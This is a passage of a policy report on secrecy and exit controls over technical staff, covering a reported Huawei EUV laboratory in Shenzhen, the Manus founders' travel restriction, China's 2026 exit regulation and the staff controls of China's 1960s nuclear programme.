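The recruits may have wanted the aliases for their own protection, because an engineer whose name never becomes public is harder to sue. Former ASML staff are bound by confidentiality clauses, and in 2019 the company won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer it accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and continued to work in Beijing with government support, according to court documents cited by Reuters.

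#### Orders not to reveal their presence

The project was classified on national security grounds. Two people told Reuters that nobody outside the compound was to know what the staff were building, or even that they were there.

The second part of that order is meant to stop accidental leaks by people who know no technical secrets. If a cousin mentions that a retired ASML engineer has moved to Shenzhen and cannot discuss his new job, a foreign analyst can guess what he is working on. But the order does little to stop someone who wants to disclose the project, because managers cannot hear everything that staff say away from work.

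Researchers elsewhere in China's lithography effort work much more openly. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, joined a state institute in Shanghai in 2021. His team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months and published its results. Heise counts Lin among the former ASML engineers recruited for the Shenzhen project, but Reuters names him only as a recruit in the wider national campaign. Asia Times found no public evidence connecting him to the Shenzhen laboratory.

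#### Cameras at the desks

About 100 recent university graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. A separate camera films each desk, and graduates who reassemble a component receive a bonus.

The sources described the cameras as a way to document the work. If a part does not fit, an engineer can presumably watch the recording to see the order in which the parts were removed. The cameras would also make it riskier to pocket a component or photograph a drawing, though they cannot stop a graduate from remembering what was on the desk. The recordings are also a security risk, because anyone who copied them would have a detailed record of the team's progress.

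#### Sleeping at work and restricted phones

Huawei has sent employees to offices, fabs and research centres around the country to work on chips. According to Reuters, those on semiconductor teams often sleep on site and are not allowed to go home during the work week. Teams with more sensitive tasks also have restricted access to their phones. These controls apply to Huawei's chip teams in general, and Reuters does not link them specifically to the Shenzhen laboratory.

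Employees who stay on site have fewer chances to talk to family and friends or to meet a recruiter for a foreign intelligence service. An outsider also cannot find the site by following them to work. Secrecy may not be the main purpose, though, because a company in a hurry might want its engineers on site to get more work out of them. The rule covers only the work week, so staff could presumably still talk to others at the weekend.

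Phone restrictions are meant to stop employees from taking photographs, making calls or sending messages inside the site. They also make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to hack a phone and listen through its microphone, or to find the site from location data. They are the only reported control aimed at leaks by phone, which travel rules do little to stop. The restrictions work only while employees are without their phones, so those who get them back on Friday evening can then call anyone.

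#### Isolated teams

Few Huawei employees know the full scope of the chip effort. One person told Reuters that the teams are kept apart and do not know what the others are working on. This limits the damage from any one leak, because an employee who polishes mirrors may not know whether the light source works or when the government expects chips.

Keeping teams isolated becomes harder as a machine nears completion, because the engineers who connect the light source, mirrors and wafer stage need to know about more than one part. The Changchun Institute of Optics, a state research institute, helped fit the light source to the prototype's optical system, so some of its staff must have known how both were performing. Managers, recruiters and the officials who pay for the work may know even more. Reuters' main sources knew the machine's status, its weaknesses and the government's deadline, so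 they probably did not spend the whole project in one isolated team.

### What the recruits received

In 2019, China began a campaign to recruit semiconductor experts working abroad. Government policy documents that Reuters reviewed promised recruits help with buying a home and a signing bonus, with the minimum set between 3 million and 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 and $700,000). These figures are better supported than most of the account because they come from documents, but they describe the national campaign. Reuters does not say how much the engineer with the false name received.

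In March 2025, the Changchun institute published an online advertisement offering lithography researchers with doctorates uncapped salaries and research grants of up to 4 million yuan, plus 1 million yuan in personal subsidies.

The money was meant to attract people, but it may also have helped keep them quiet. A well-paid engineer has less reason to sell information, and one who has bought a subsidised home in China has more to lose by leaving. A signing bonus does less to discourage either once the engineer has received it, unless the employer can demand it back.

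Two other people told Reuters that some recruits who had become citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and could keep their foreign nationality. China officially prohibits dual citizenship, and the government did not answer questions about the practice. The passports may have let these recruits work on the project legally, because companies doing secret work must normally use Chinese nationals.

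They also created a security problem. An engineer whose employer collects only his Chinese passport still has a foreign one. He might have trouble at the border if he entered China on the Chinese passport or if officials had issued an exit ban, but he could ask a foreign embassy for help and would have a country to go to if he got out. The managers of a covert fab would therefore want to hold both passports.

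Recruitment also reveals information about the project to people who never join it and so are not bound by the rules at its worksite. Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. They may have known nothing about the Shenzhen project, but the approaches showed them which skills Huawei wanted.

### How long the secret lasted

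Reuters describes the prototype as the result of a six-year government effort, which suggests the work went on for years before the public heard of the laboratory in December 2025. Reuters does not say when the laboratory opened.

In March 2025, according to Asia Times, Chinese media reported that Huawei was testing a customised EUV machine at a factory in Dongguan, which borders Shenzhen. They said the Changchun institute was responsible for the optics and that Huawei and the state-backed toolmaker SiCarrier were coordinating more than 3,000 researchers. If this was the prototype that Reuters later described, some details of the project became public within weeks of the machine's completion. However, the reported locations differ, so the two reports may concern different machines.

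China's public goal of chip self-sufficiency also gave the project cover, as its institutes were openly advertising for lithography researchers. Outsiders knew that the country was trying to build an EUV machine, but not where the work was happening, who was doing it or how far they had got. Several people eventually disclosed much of this to a Reuters reporter, including the city, the role of former ASML staff, the completion date, the problems with the optics and the use of false names. Reuters did not publish the address or name anyone as a member of the laboratory's staff. The technical details that a rival engineer would want also stayed largely secret, but in the case of a covert fab, disclosing the location and purpose alone could expose a treaty violation.

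Public records can also reveal a secret project. Potkin's article about China's DUV machines identified the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, a state-owned company with no website. A source described the company's role. Corporate and recruitment records showed that it shared an address with Yuliangsheng, a lithography start-up already known to be testing a DUV machine.

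The Shenzhen case provides little evidence about whether travel controls work. Reuters does not mention passport collection, travel approval or exit bans at the laboratory. Staff on a classified project would probably need permission to go abroad, but nobody has reported how managers applied that rule. It is also unknown whether the sources worked at the site or had ever signed a secrecy agreement. Heise writes that Reuters spoke to people involved in the project, but Reuters describes its main sources only as people with knowledge of it. They could have been employees, suppliers, recruiters or officials, and could have spoken from inside or outside China.

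Thousands of engineers reportedly worked on the wider effort, but only a handful of people are known to have talked to Reuters. That could mean the controls kept nearly everyone else silent, or that reporters never contacted most of them. Other projects may have stayed secret, so this case cannot show how often such secrets get out.

The publication date also does not show when foreign intelligence services learned of the laboratory. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (December 2025) cited a China watcher who suggested that the Dutch authorities had suffered a "massive security failure". They may have missed the recruitment of ASML's former engineers, or known about it and been unable to stop it. Dutch intelligence had warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting employees of Western technology companies.

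By June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made a different claim, telling ASML's leaders that Washington believed one of the company's own EUV machines could be operating in China, according to DutchNews' *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (2026). ASML answered that it knew the location of all 340 EUV machines it had built and that none were in China. US officials declined to give Bloomberg any evidence, saying the information was sensitive. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026), the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, refused to discuss publicly what other countries had shared with the Netherlands. American or Dutch intelligence could have known about the Shenzhen laboratory for years before December 2025, or learned of it from Reuters.

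## The Manus founders and the exit rules of September 2026

Nobody has described how the Shenzhen laboratory's managers handle foreign travel. A better-documented case of officials keeping technology executives in China concerns Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents rather than chips. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks, such as booking a trip, with little supervision. Manus's founders had already moved abroad when the Chinese government decided to stop an American company from owning their firm.

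### Manus and the Meta deal

The Beijing company Butterfly Effect launched Manus in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that July. Chinese companies that want to distance themselves from China often move there (Fortune, 2026). In December, Meta announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion and that the start-up would shut down its operations in China.

China's Commerce Ministry began assessing Meta's acquisition of Manus in January 2026, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). Fortune reports that Chinese authorities pointed to Manus's continued reliance on Chinese talent and technology.

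In March, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, summoned two of the Singapore-based founders to Beijing: Xiao Hong, the chief executive, and Ji Yichao, the chief scientist. The Financial Times reported on 25 March that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) attributes this to three people familiar with the matter. OODA Loop's *China reviews $2bn Manus sale to Meta* reports that the questions concerned the company's entities inside China. The Standard's *China bars Manus co founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reports that the two men could still travel within the country and that Meta said the deal fully complied with the law.

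On 27 April the NDRC's office for security reviews of foreign investment prohibited a foreign acquisition of Manus and ordered the parties to withdraw. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) describes the order as a one-line statement that gave no reasons and did not name Meta.

The companies took several months to separate. Meta shut Manus's staff out of its internal data systems at the beginning of June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). By early September, Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by IDG Capital and the Chinese investment firm Boyu Capital,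 according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

The same day, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that the authorities had lifted the restrictions on both founders. Its article, *Manus Raises $500 Million After Takeover Turmoil* (2026), cites one unnamed source for this, but also reports that Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for a product launch. His restriction therefore lasted about six months at most. A second source told the newspaper that Tencent and other earlier investors had bought Manus's shares back from Meta, leaving the company with mainly Chinese owners. In December, Lianhe Zaobao's *How Did Manus Slip Free?* (2026) reported that the company was still in Singapore, with more than 100 employees there and Xiao as chief executive.

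The founders may have been under a formal exit ban, but no authority is known to have published a decision. The newspaper called the restriction on Xiao *biankong*, or border control, which suggests an entry in the border database rather than just an official's warning.

The restriction worked only because the founders went to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them. An exit ban cannot bring anyone home, and an engineer who had already told a foreign government about a covert fab would be unlikely to answer such a summons. The restriction also did not keep the founders' knowledge in China permanently, since Xiao returned to Singapore after Meta gave up the company. Nobody has reported why the authorities let him leave, but the sequence suggests that they wanted to keep the founders in China until the deal was undone. A covert fab's existence would remain sensitive for years, so its managers would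 have no similar point at which to let an engineer leave.

Moving to Singapore gave the founders little protection from the Chinese government. In July, Chee Hong Tat, Singapore's national development minister, said China's intervention had not violated local law. He added that it is up to the government of a technology company's home country to decide whether the company may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026).

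### What Order No. 841 provides

The Manus restrictions predate Order No. 841, which Premier Li Qiang signed and the government announced on 31 July 2026. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) gives the Order's starting date as 15 September. In an official question-and-answer document that Zhitongcaijing (2026) reposted, the government listed illegal technology transfer by people who have left China among the problems it wanted to address, along with cross-border gambling and telephone fraud. Much of the Order deals with other subjects, such as warnings about dangerous destinations, entry bans on foreigners and the agencies that help people apply for visas.

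Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) sets out the first seven articles in Chinese and English. Article 3 requires travellers to have true and lawful reasons for leaving. Immigration officers checking those reasons may ask questions and require documents and electronic data, and travellers must cooperate. The officers may refuse to let anyone leave who lies or presents false papers. Anyone who writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy.

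Article 3 does not define electronic data, so an officer could perhaps ask to see emails or messages on a phone. If an engineer claims to be going on holiday but is carrying a foreign job offer, officers can turn him back on the spot, without a ministry's decision or evidence that he has leaked anything. Article 3 also applies to retired and former employees. Observers cited by Asia Times (2026) say these people previously had no duty to explain their travel plans.

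Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law already allowed officials to stop a person from leaving the country on national security grounds, and officials reportedly stopped the Manus founders during a regulatory review. The same observers are therefore wrong to say that officials could previously stop a person only during a criminal investigation.

Article 4 of the Order sets out three grounds for an exit ban:

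| Ground | Who decides | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's provincial government after an embassy or similar body has verified the facts | Six months to three years after the person returns |
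| Breach of export-control, technology-trade or similar rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | The Commerce Ministry or another relevant State Council department | No term given |

The second ground could apply to an engineer who talked to a foreign official at a conference and then returned home. If the conversation amounted to spying, though, criminal prosecution would be a far more serious threat to the engineer than a travel ban.

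The ground for technology breaches applies only if a person has broken a rule and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. Asia Times presents these conditions as alternatives, which makes the power look wider than it is. Cheng Xiezhong, a law professor whom it quotes, cites unauthorised exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) and transfers of key industrial technology as examples. He treats them as dangers to national security already covered by Article 12 of the parent law. That reading would help the government answer the objection that only a statute can restrict personal liberty, because the ban would rest on the statute and the Order would merely spell out one case.

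Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that bans for technology breaches have no fixed time limit. Officials may still have to renew them, however. A notice that the Shandong courts (2019) circulated capped most border-control listings at three months at a time, and those for suspects in major national security cases at a year. If similar caps still apply and cover ministries, officials would have to reconsider an engineer's listing periodically, but Article 4 doesn't limit the number of renewals.

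Article 6 requires the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to seek redress. Without such notice, a person may learn of a ban only at the airport. However, the authority need not tell the person anything if doing so could affect national security, a criminal investigation or a similar matter. A ban imposed to protect "technological security" could easily fall under that exception.

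### The rules on outbound investment and supply chains

The State Council's regulation on outbound investment, Order No. 837, took effect on 1 July 2026. Article 13, as translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026), bars investors from transferring prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising people to work there, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. Investors need permission to transfer restricted technology in any of these ways. A company could therefore break the rules by posting an engineer to its own foreign subsidiary, even if it shipped no equipment or documents.

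The penalties in Article 27 are fines, confiscation of gains, and orders to stop or sell the investment, with separate fines for the individuals responsible, but not exit bans. Article 14 leaves the exit and entry of personnel to other laws, and Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms, finds that the regulation creates no new approval system for exports. However, CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) argues that the two Orders together provide an express legal basis for restricting travel in technology-export cases. Presumably a posting that broke the investment rules could then count as the breach that Order No. 841 requires for an exit ban.

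The investment rules also apply to individuals. Yu, Xie and Huang (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, warn that the rules may reach companies and assets in Singapore owned by people with Chinese passports. Freshfields' *PRC’s First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026) says the rules also cover the "Singapore wash", in which owners move Chinese technology into an offshore company so that a later sale looks purely foreign. Freshfields expects regulators to trace where a technology came from, as they did with Manus, rather than rely on where the owner registered the company.

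A third regulation, Order No. 834 on the security of industrial and supply chains, took effect on 7 April. Freshfields discusses it as a source of countermeasures against foreign pressure and does not say that it authorizes exit bans.

### A chip engineer who takes a job in Singapore

Suppose an engineer at a private chip company in Shanghai accepts a job at a fab in Singapore. She knows how to etch patterns into wafers, has never had access to state secrets and still holds her passport.

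She can accept the job without breaking the rules, but she would break them if she transferred technology that China controls without the necessary licence. Song and Guan (2026), who are also lawyers at Han Kun, advise companies to check whether cloud storage, remote access, portable devices or even conversation could amount to a transfer. If the engineer copied controlled etching recipes to an online folder and opened it in Singapore, officials would have a strong case. It would be harder to make a case over what she remembered, although explaining a controlled process to her new colleagues might also count as a transfer.

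By then, however, she would be in Singapore, where an exit ban could not stop her. She might not yet have transferred anything when she was at the airport in Shanghai. Article 4 applies to a person who violates the rules, and the word "may" qualifies the harm rather than the violation. To use it before she left, officials would need evidence that she had already violated the rules, for example by describing a production step in a video interview.

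A Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, who writes as "Xinghe Duke", reads the clause more broadly. He says that foreign companies used to get around China's export controls by hiring Chinese engineers to build identical factories abroad, and that the regulation prevents this. He is right that officials can act before any harm occurs. But the wording still requires a breach, so it does not cover every engineer with a foreign job offer. If officials could not find a breach, they could use the older national security ground, which does not require one.

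The rules that apply also depend on how she moves. If her Chinese employer posted her to a subsidiary in Singapore, the employer would be subject to the investment rules and would need permission to transfer restricted technology through her. If she joined an unrelated company in return for shares, she might count as an investor herself. When Freshfields wrote about the regulation in June, the government had not yet issued the detailed rules for individuals.

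The Commerce Ministry or another State Council department would decide on the ban, and immigration officers would enforce it. Her employer could report her but could not impose a ban. The department should give her written reasons, unless it decided that telling her could affect national security. In that case she might learn of the ban only at passport control, where officers pass on whatever the department included in its notice to them.

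Article 6 does not specify how she could seek redress. Under China's general administrative law, she could normally ask the ministry to reconsider its decision or sue it. Either would be difficult if she did not know which department had banned her or what it believed she had done. A successful challenge could also come too late to save the job in Singapore.

If there is no ban, she is probably safest telling the border officer the truth. Taking a job abroad is a lawful reason to travel, and pretending to be a tourist would itself give the officer grounds to stop her. But an honest answer might prompt the officer to contact a ministry.

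### How wide the power is

Song and Guan maintain that the authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. Article 4 does not state this directly, but it follows from the article's requirement of a breach. They describe the Order as an attempt to balance openness and security rather than to tighten controls on movement. Yet their advice singles out research staff in chips, AI, aerospace and similar fields for particular attention. On this reading, an engineer's occupation cannot justify a ban, but it can make officials more likely to look for a breach.

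Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, is more concerned about how officials will use the Order. He told the news agency AFP that security and criminal activities "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted". The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), which carries the AFP report, also cites his concern about Min Zin, an American political analyst whom China detained in June. That case is weak evidence about the technology clause, because it involved a foreigner and predates the Order, but it supports Chong's broader point that the authorities may restrict a wide range of people.

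The two readings are compatible if Han Kun is describing what the clause permits and Chong is predicting how officials will behave. The older national security ground strengthens Chong's case because it requires no breach. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, links the new article to Manus and goes further than either. It reads Article 4 as a clear legal basis for barring anyone who may endanger national security from leaving, whether or not that person has broken an export rule. This reading describes the older law fairly but is hard to reconcile with the wording of the technology clause.

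The clause also would not clearly have covered the Manus founders. Officials reportedly questioned them about foreign-investment rules, which Article 4 does not name. But the article refers to export-control, technology-trade "or other regulations", so a ministry might argue that the last phrase includes investment rules.

On the day the Order took effect, Chong told AFP that outsiders would learn how China applied it only once there were cases. The first cases may be hard to identify, because the authorities can withhold the reasons for a ban and an engineer who does receive them may prefer not to talk to a reporter. Dylan Loh, of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, told AFP that the rules "send a message" that China will act against leaks in sensitive areas. That message could deter people even if ministries rarely used the rules.

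### Approval lists outside the Order

The approval requirements that Bloomberg reported at AI companies were in place by May 2026, two months before the government announced Order No. 841, and do not depend on it. Song and Guan find no general exit-approval system in the Order and treat employers' approval rules and passport collection as separate from exit bans. They add that a ministry can still impose an exit ban on someone whose employer has approved the trip.

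Asia Times describes similar controls in the rare-earth industry since mid-2025. It reports that authorities in parts of the country have tried barring specialists from joining similar foreign companies for three years after they leave their jobs, and requiring the relatives of core staff to apply well in advance to go abroad. It does not name its source for these trials. If the account is accurate, officials were controlling relatives' travel in one industry before Bloomberg reported the practice among AI and chip executives.

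Order No. 841 may nevertheless lead employers to control more trips. Song and Guan recommend that technology companies assess key staff before they travel, define what they may discuss and keep written records. A cautious company could turn that assessment into its own travel approval process to avoid blame for a leak.

Officials may also find an approval list easier to use than a ban. Article 6 entitles most people under an exit ban to written reasons and information about redress, but it does not apply when a company or agency refuses to approve a trip. An engineer who is told only that it is a bad time to attend a conference in Singapore has no formal decision to challenge.

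## China's nuclear and missile staff

China hid tens of thousands of people who were building its first nuclear weapons and missiles, decades before AI companies began collecting passports. It tested an atomic bomb on 16 October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. China has since opened some of the sites, and the United States has declassified much of what it knew at the time. Researchers can therefore compare what the staff were ordered to hide with what the United States found out, which nobody can yet do for the Shenzhen laboratory.

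### Plant 221

The main weapons site was Plant 221, on the Jinyintan grassland in Qinghai province, more than 3,000 metres above sea level. Building began in August 1958, and Jinyintan disappeared from Chinese maps that year, according to *Plant 221*, a New York Times report carried by The Independent. Up to 30,000 scientists, workers and guards lived there at its peak, and nobody could enter without a pass. The plant was also known as the Qinghai Provincial Mining Zone, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That name would have plausibly explained the trucks, the railway and the explosions.

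Officials first cleared the surrounding land because they feared spies, saboteurs and a local uprising. Yin Shusheng, a police officer who investigated the clearances in 1963, wrote in a 2012 memoir that officials had expelled up to 9,000 Tibetan and Mongolian herders and hundreds had died on the way. The plant still depended on its neighbours, and one herder told the New York Times that their family had supplied the scientists with meat and milk and had not dared to talk about it.

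Personnel officers screened recruits for political reliability, looking at their class background, their past and any relatives abroad. Hecker (2026) points out in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that the officers could not be so strict with the leading scientists, many of whom had trained in Europe or the United States. Siegfried Hecker directed Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1986 to 1997 and has visited China about 40 times.

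Passing the screening did not protect people for long. During the Cultural Revolution, the political purge that Mao Zedong began in 1966, the plant came under suspicion because Soviet experts had helped to build it. Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked there and later wrote a lightly fictionalised memoir, says officials detained and interrogated about 4,000 workers in the nuclear project. About 50 were executed, beaten to death or driven to suicide, including Qian Jin, a top scientist at the plant.

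*Once Secret, China's Atomic City Opens Its Doors to History* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports that workers could not tell their families where they were or what they were doing. Like other Chinese defence plants of the period, Plant 221 used numbered post-office boxes so that relatives could write without learning its location. The best description of letter censorship comes from soldiers who served at Lop Nur, the test site in the Xinjiang region. They told LABRATS, an organisation for people affected by nuclear tests, that censors checked their letters and that leaks led to punishment. If anyone asked, the soldiers were to say they worked at a cement factory called Yonghong.

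Soldiers who had served at Plant 221 told their families they had spent the years growing potatoes, according to The World of Chinese's *Factory 221* (2015). A dull cover story is probably easier to maintain than silence, because relatives are less likely to keep asking questions.

Some families moved to the plant. Lin Jiuxing, whom Wang and Zheng interviewed, was born in Shandong province in 1964 and later moved to Qinghai with his mother and sisters to join his father. He attended the plant's technical school and then worked in its transport department. Bringing families to the site reduced the need for letters home and placed workers' closest relatives under the same controls. The reported approval rule for executives' families similarly keeps spouses and children within the government's reach today.

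### Wang Ganchang and Deng Jiaxian

Wang Ganchang was already well known abroad when he joined the bomb programme. He received his doctorate in Berlin in 1934 under Lise Meitner, one of the discoverers of nuclear fission, and in the late 1950s his team at an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, discovered a new antiparticle. Officials had also given him a secret mission to the Korean front in April 1952, days after he became associate director of the Institute of Modern Physics in Beijing, to investigate suspected American "atomic shells", according to *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010).

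In 1961 Wang agreed to work on the bomb and took the name Wang Jing, which Chinese biographies say he used for 17 years. He led the experimental work. The alias kept his real name out of everyday conversation and paperwork, as the false names at the Shenzhen laboratory were meant to do, but physicists abroad could still notice that a prominent colleague had stopped publishing in scientific journals. In 1942 a Soviet physicist had inferred from a similar silence in American journals that the United States was working on a bomb.

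Wang gave up the alias in 1978. In 1979 he attended a banquet in Washington under his own name and talked with Harold Agnew, then the director of Los Alamos, the leading American weapons laboratory. Hecker writes that when Agnew was asked about his interests, he answered "defense science", and Wang replied that this was nice. Agnew did not know that Wang, who was famous for his published physics, had also spent 17 years on weapons work and was a founder of the Chinese bomb programme.

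Deng Jiaxian was much less prominent. Born in 1924, he completed a doctorate at Purdue University in 1950 and sailed for China nine days after graduating, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China's 'father of 2 bombs' only emerged from the shadows* (2024). In 1958 he began leading the bomb's design team, whose members were mostly recent graduates with an average age of 23. He could not tell his wife, Xu Luxi, what he would be doing or where he would be. While he was working on the bomb, his superiors did not let him visit his seriously ill mother, and he reached her deathbed only after the 1964 test.

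Deng lived under secrecy for 28 years because he worked on nuclear weapons until he died of cancer in July 1986. Liu Zhen writes in the newspaper's article that the public learned Deng's name only a month before his death.

But Deng was not completely isolated from foreigners. In 1971 he met his old friend Yang Chen-ning, a Nobel laureate who lived in the United States and was visiting China for the first time in more than 20 years. Officials must have known about the meeting and evidently trusted Deng to keep quiet.

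Both men had chosen to work in China and appear to have believed in the project. Official memorials celebrate such people, so their stories provide little evidence of how the controls worked on someone who wanted to leave. Wei told the New York Times that some former plant officials had urged him not to dwell on the persecution there.

### Qian Xuesen, whom the United States would not let go

The best-known case in this history of a government holding a specialist is that of Qian Xuesen, whom the United States held. Qian, a rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory and advised the US military during the Second World War. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. In June 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because the FBI believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

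Qian could no longer do much of his work, and he decided to return to China. In August, officials ordered him not to leave and customs officers seized his papers. In September, immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. The government then ordered his deportation but would not let him leave, because the military feared what he could do for China. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official, reportedly said Qian was worth several divisions of troops.

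For the next five years Qian taught and did unclassified research in California, where he had to report to immigration officers and could not leave Los Angeles County without permission. In June 1955 he hid an appeal for help in a letter to a relative in Belgium, and it reached a senior official in Beijing. That August, while American and Chinese diplomats were negotiating in Geneva over citizens each side had detained, the United States let him leave. In 1956 he became the first head of the Fifth Academy, China's missile research organisation. China launched its first domestically built missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960, and in 1966 it fired a missile carrying a live nuclear warhead.

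The restrictions delayed Qian's work for China by five years, and some of what he knew about American rockets must have become outdated in that time. But the United States also lost his help with its own missiles, and he left with good reason to resent the country. Kimball later called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

The managers of a covert fab would have a harder task, because they would need an engineer to keep working as well as stay in the country. They could not shut him out of secret work, as the Americans did with Qian, because that work would be their reason for holding him. An engineer kept in the fab against his will would continue to learn its secrets, and Qian's letter shows that even a closely watched man can get a message out. But China would have the advantage that a Chinese engineer working in China would usually have no foreign government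 asking for his release, whereas Washington eventually faced pressure from another government that wanted Qian back.

Exit controls also depend on officials knowing whom to stop. In the summer of 1950, American officials detained a famous rocket scientist, while Deng, an unknown 26-year-old with a new doctorate, sailed home. He went on to design China's bomb.

### What Washington knew in 1964

American intelligence on the Chinese bomb came largely from the air. Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, explain that the United States used satellites and U-2 spy planes flown by pilots from Taiwan. *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (CIA, 1963) attributes its new information "mainly" to photography.

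Photographs taken the next year revealed the test site at Lop Nur. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), an estimate dated 26 August, describes a 325-foot tower there inside a partial circle almost four miles across. Workers were building bunkers and instrument positions. Analysts concluded that the site could be ready in about two months, and China tested its bomb there 51 days after the estimate.

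The same analysts nevertheless predicted that the test would come after the end of 1964. They expected China to use plutonium, which is made in a reactor, and the only suitable reactor they had found was a small one at Baotou in northern China. They thought it had started up in late 1963 or early 1964 and that China would need at least another 18 months to have a device ready, which made mid-1965 the earliest possible date. They admitted that it was odd to prepare a test site without a bomb, but suggested that China might have started early because Lop Nur was so remote.

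The bomb used uranium-235, the rarer form of uranium that can sustain an explosion. It came from a plant at Lanzhou, in north-western China, that separated it from the more common form by forcing uranium gas through a series of barriers. The United States had photographed the plant in 1959 and September 1963, and both times analysts judged that it was not operating. Hughes's *The Chinese Test*, a State Department memorandum written two weeks after the explosion, reports that most experts also thought the plant's single main building was too small to produce weapons-grade uranium. But the plant had begun producing it by late 1963, according to Burr (2014) in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*.

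US officials learned about the uranium only after the test, from technical evidence that the US Air Force collected. Even then, Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, could not explain where China had got it. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) still noted "serious gaps" in analysts' information.

Some people got the date right. Allen Whiting, a China specialist at the State Department, argued that nobody would build such a tower unless a test was near. According to Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb*, Whiting had also seen a CIA report that Premier Zhou Enlai had told Mali's president, Modibo Keita, to expect a test in October. The CIA report is unavailable, so Burr relies on a 1996 interview with Whiting. In September 1964 the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any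 time. Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced on 29 September that an explosion might come soon.

If Whiting remembered correctly, the most damaging leak about the date came from the head of the Chinese government, who wanted Mali's political support. Collecting passports and censoring letters at Plant 221 could not have prevented that leak.

### What the staff controls hid

| Subject | What Washington believed before the test | Main reason |
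|---|---|---|
| Lop Nur test site | Correctly identified it and judged when it would be ready | Photographs showed the tower and bunkers |
| Plant 221 | Suspected a weapons complex near Qinghai Lake | Its size and buildings were visible from above |
| Date of the test | CIA expected it after 1964; Whiting expected October | CIA misjudged the fuel; Whiting relied on the tower and Zhou's remark |
| Bomb's fuel | Expected plutonium, but China used uranium | Photographs did not show that the Lanzhou plant was producing weapons-grade material |

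Secrecy succeeded most clearly at Lanzhou. An operator there could have told the Americans that the plant was running, or a chemist could have told them how pure the uranium was, and either fact would have undermined the forecast. No such informant appears in the declassified record, although parts of it are redacted.

The controls on staff may not have been what kept the secret. The United States had no embassy in Beijing and few ways to meet Chinese nuclear workers, so it might have failed to recruit one even if the plants had been much less strict. Its experts also drew the wrong conclusion from the photographs they had, partly because they underestimated Chinese engineers.

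Staff controls could hide even less from the Soviet Union. Soviet advisers had helped choose the site of Plant 221, and the base was a replica of the Soviet closed city Arzamas-16, according to the Nuclear Museum. Moscow cut off its help as relations broke down in 1959 and 1960, but Soviet engineers still knew what they had seen. A covert fab that relied on foreign suppliers or former employees of foreign companies would have the same problem.

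The remaining uncertainty still helped China. American officials considered attacking the nuclear sites in 1963 and 1964. Burr reports that a State Department study of April 1964 warned that even a successful attack might miss undiscovered installations, leaving China able to continue its nuclear program. Under a chip treaty, by contrast, other states might demand an inspection on suspicion alone, without needing to know every site.

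Satellites would probably have similar strengths and weaknesses against a covert fab. They could show a large new building and its power lines but might not reveal which chips it made. Electricity use could also be a clue. Hughes doubted that China had a second uranium plant like the one at Lanzhou because it would have needed about 100 megawatts, which was hard to reconcile with what Washington knew of the Chinese power grid.

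### Foreign travel by weapons scientists since the 1970s

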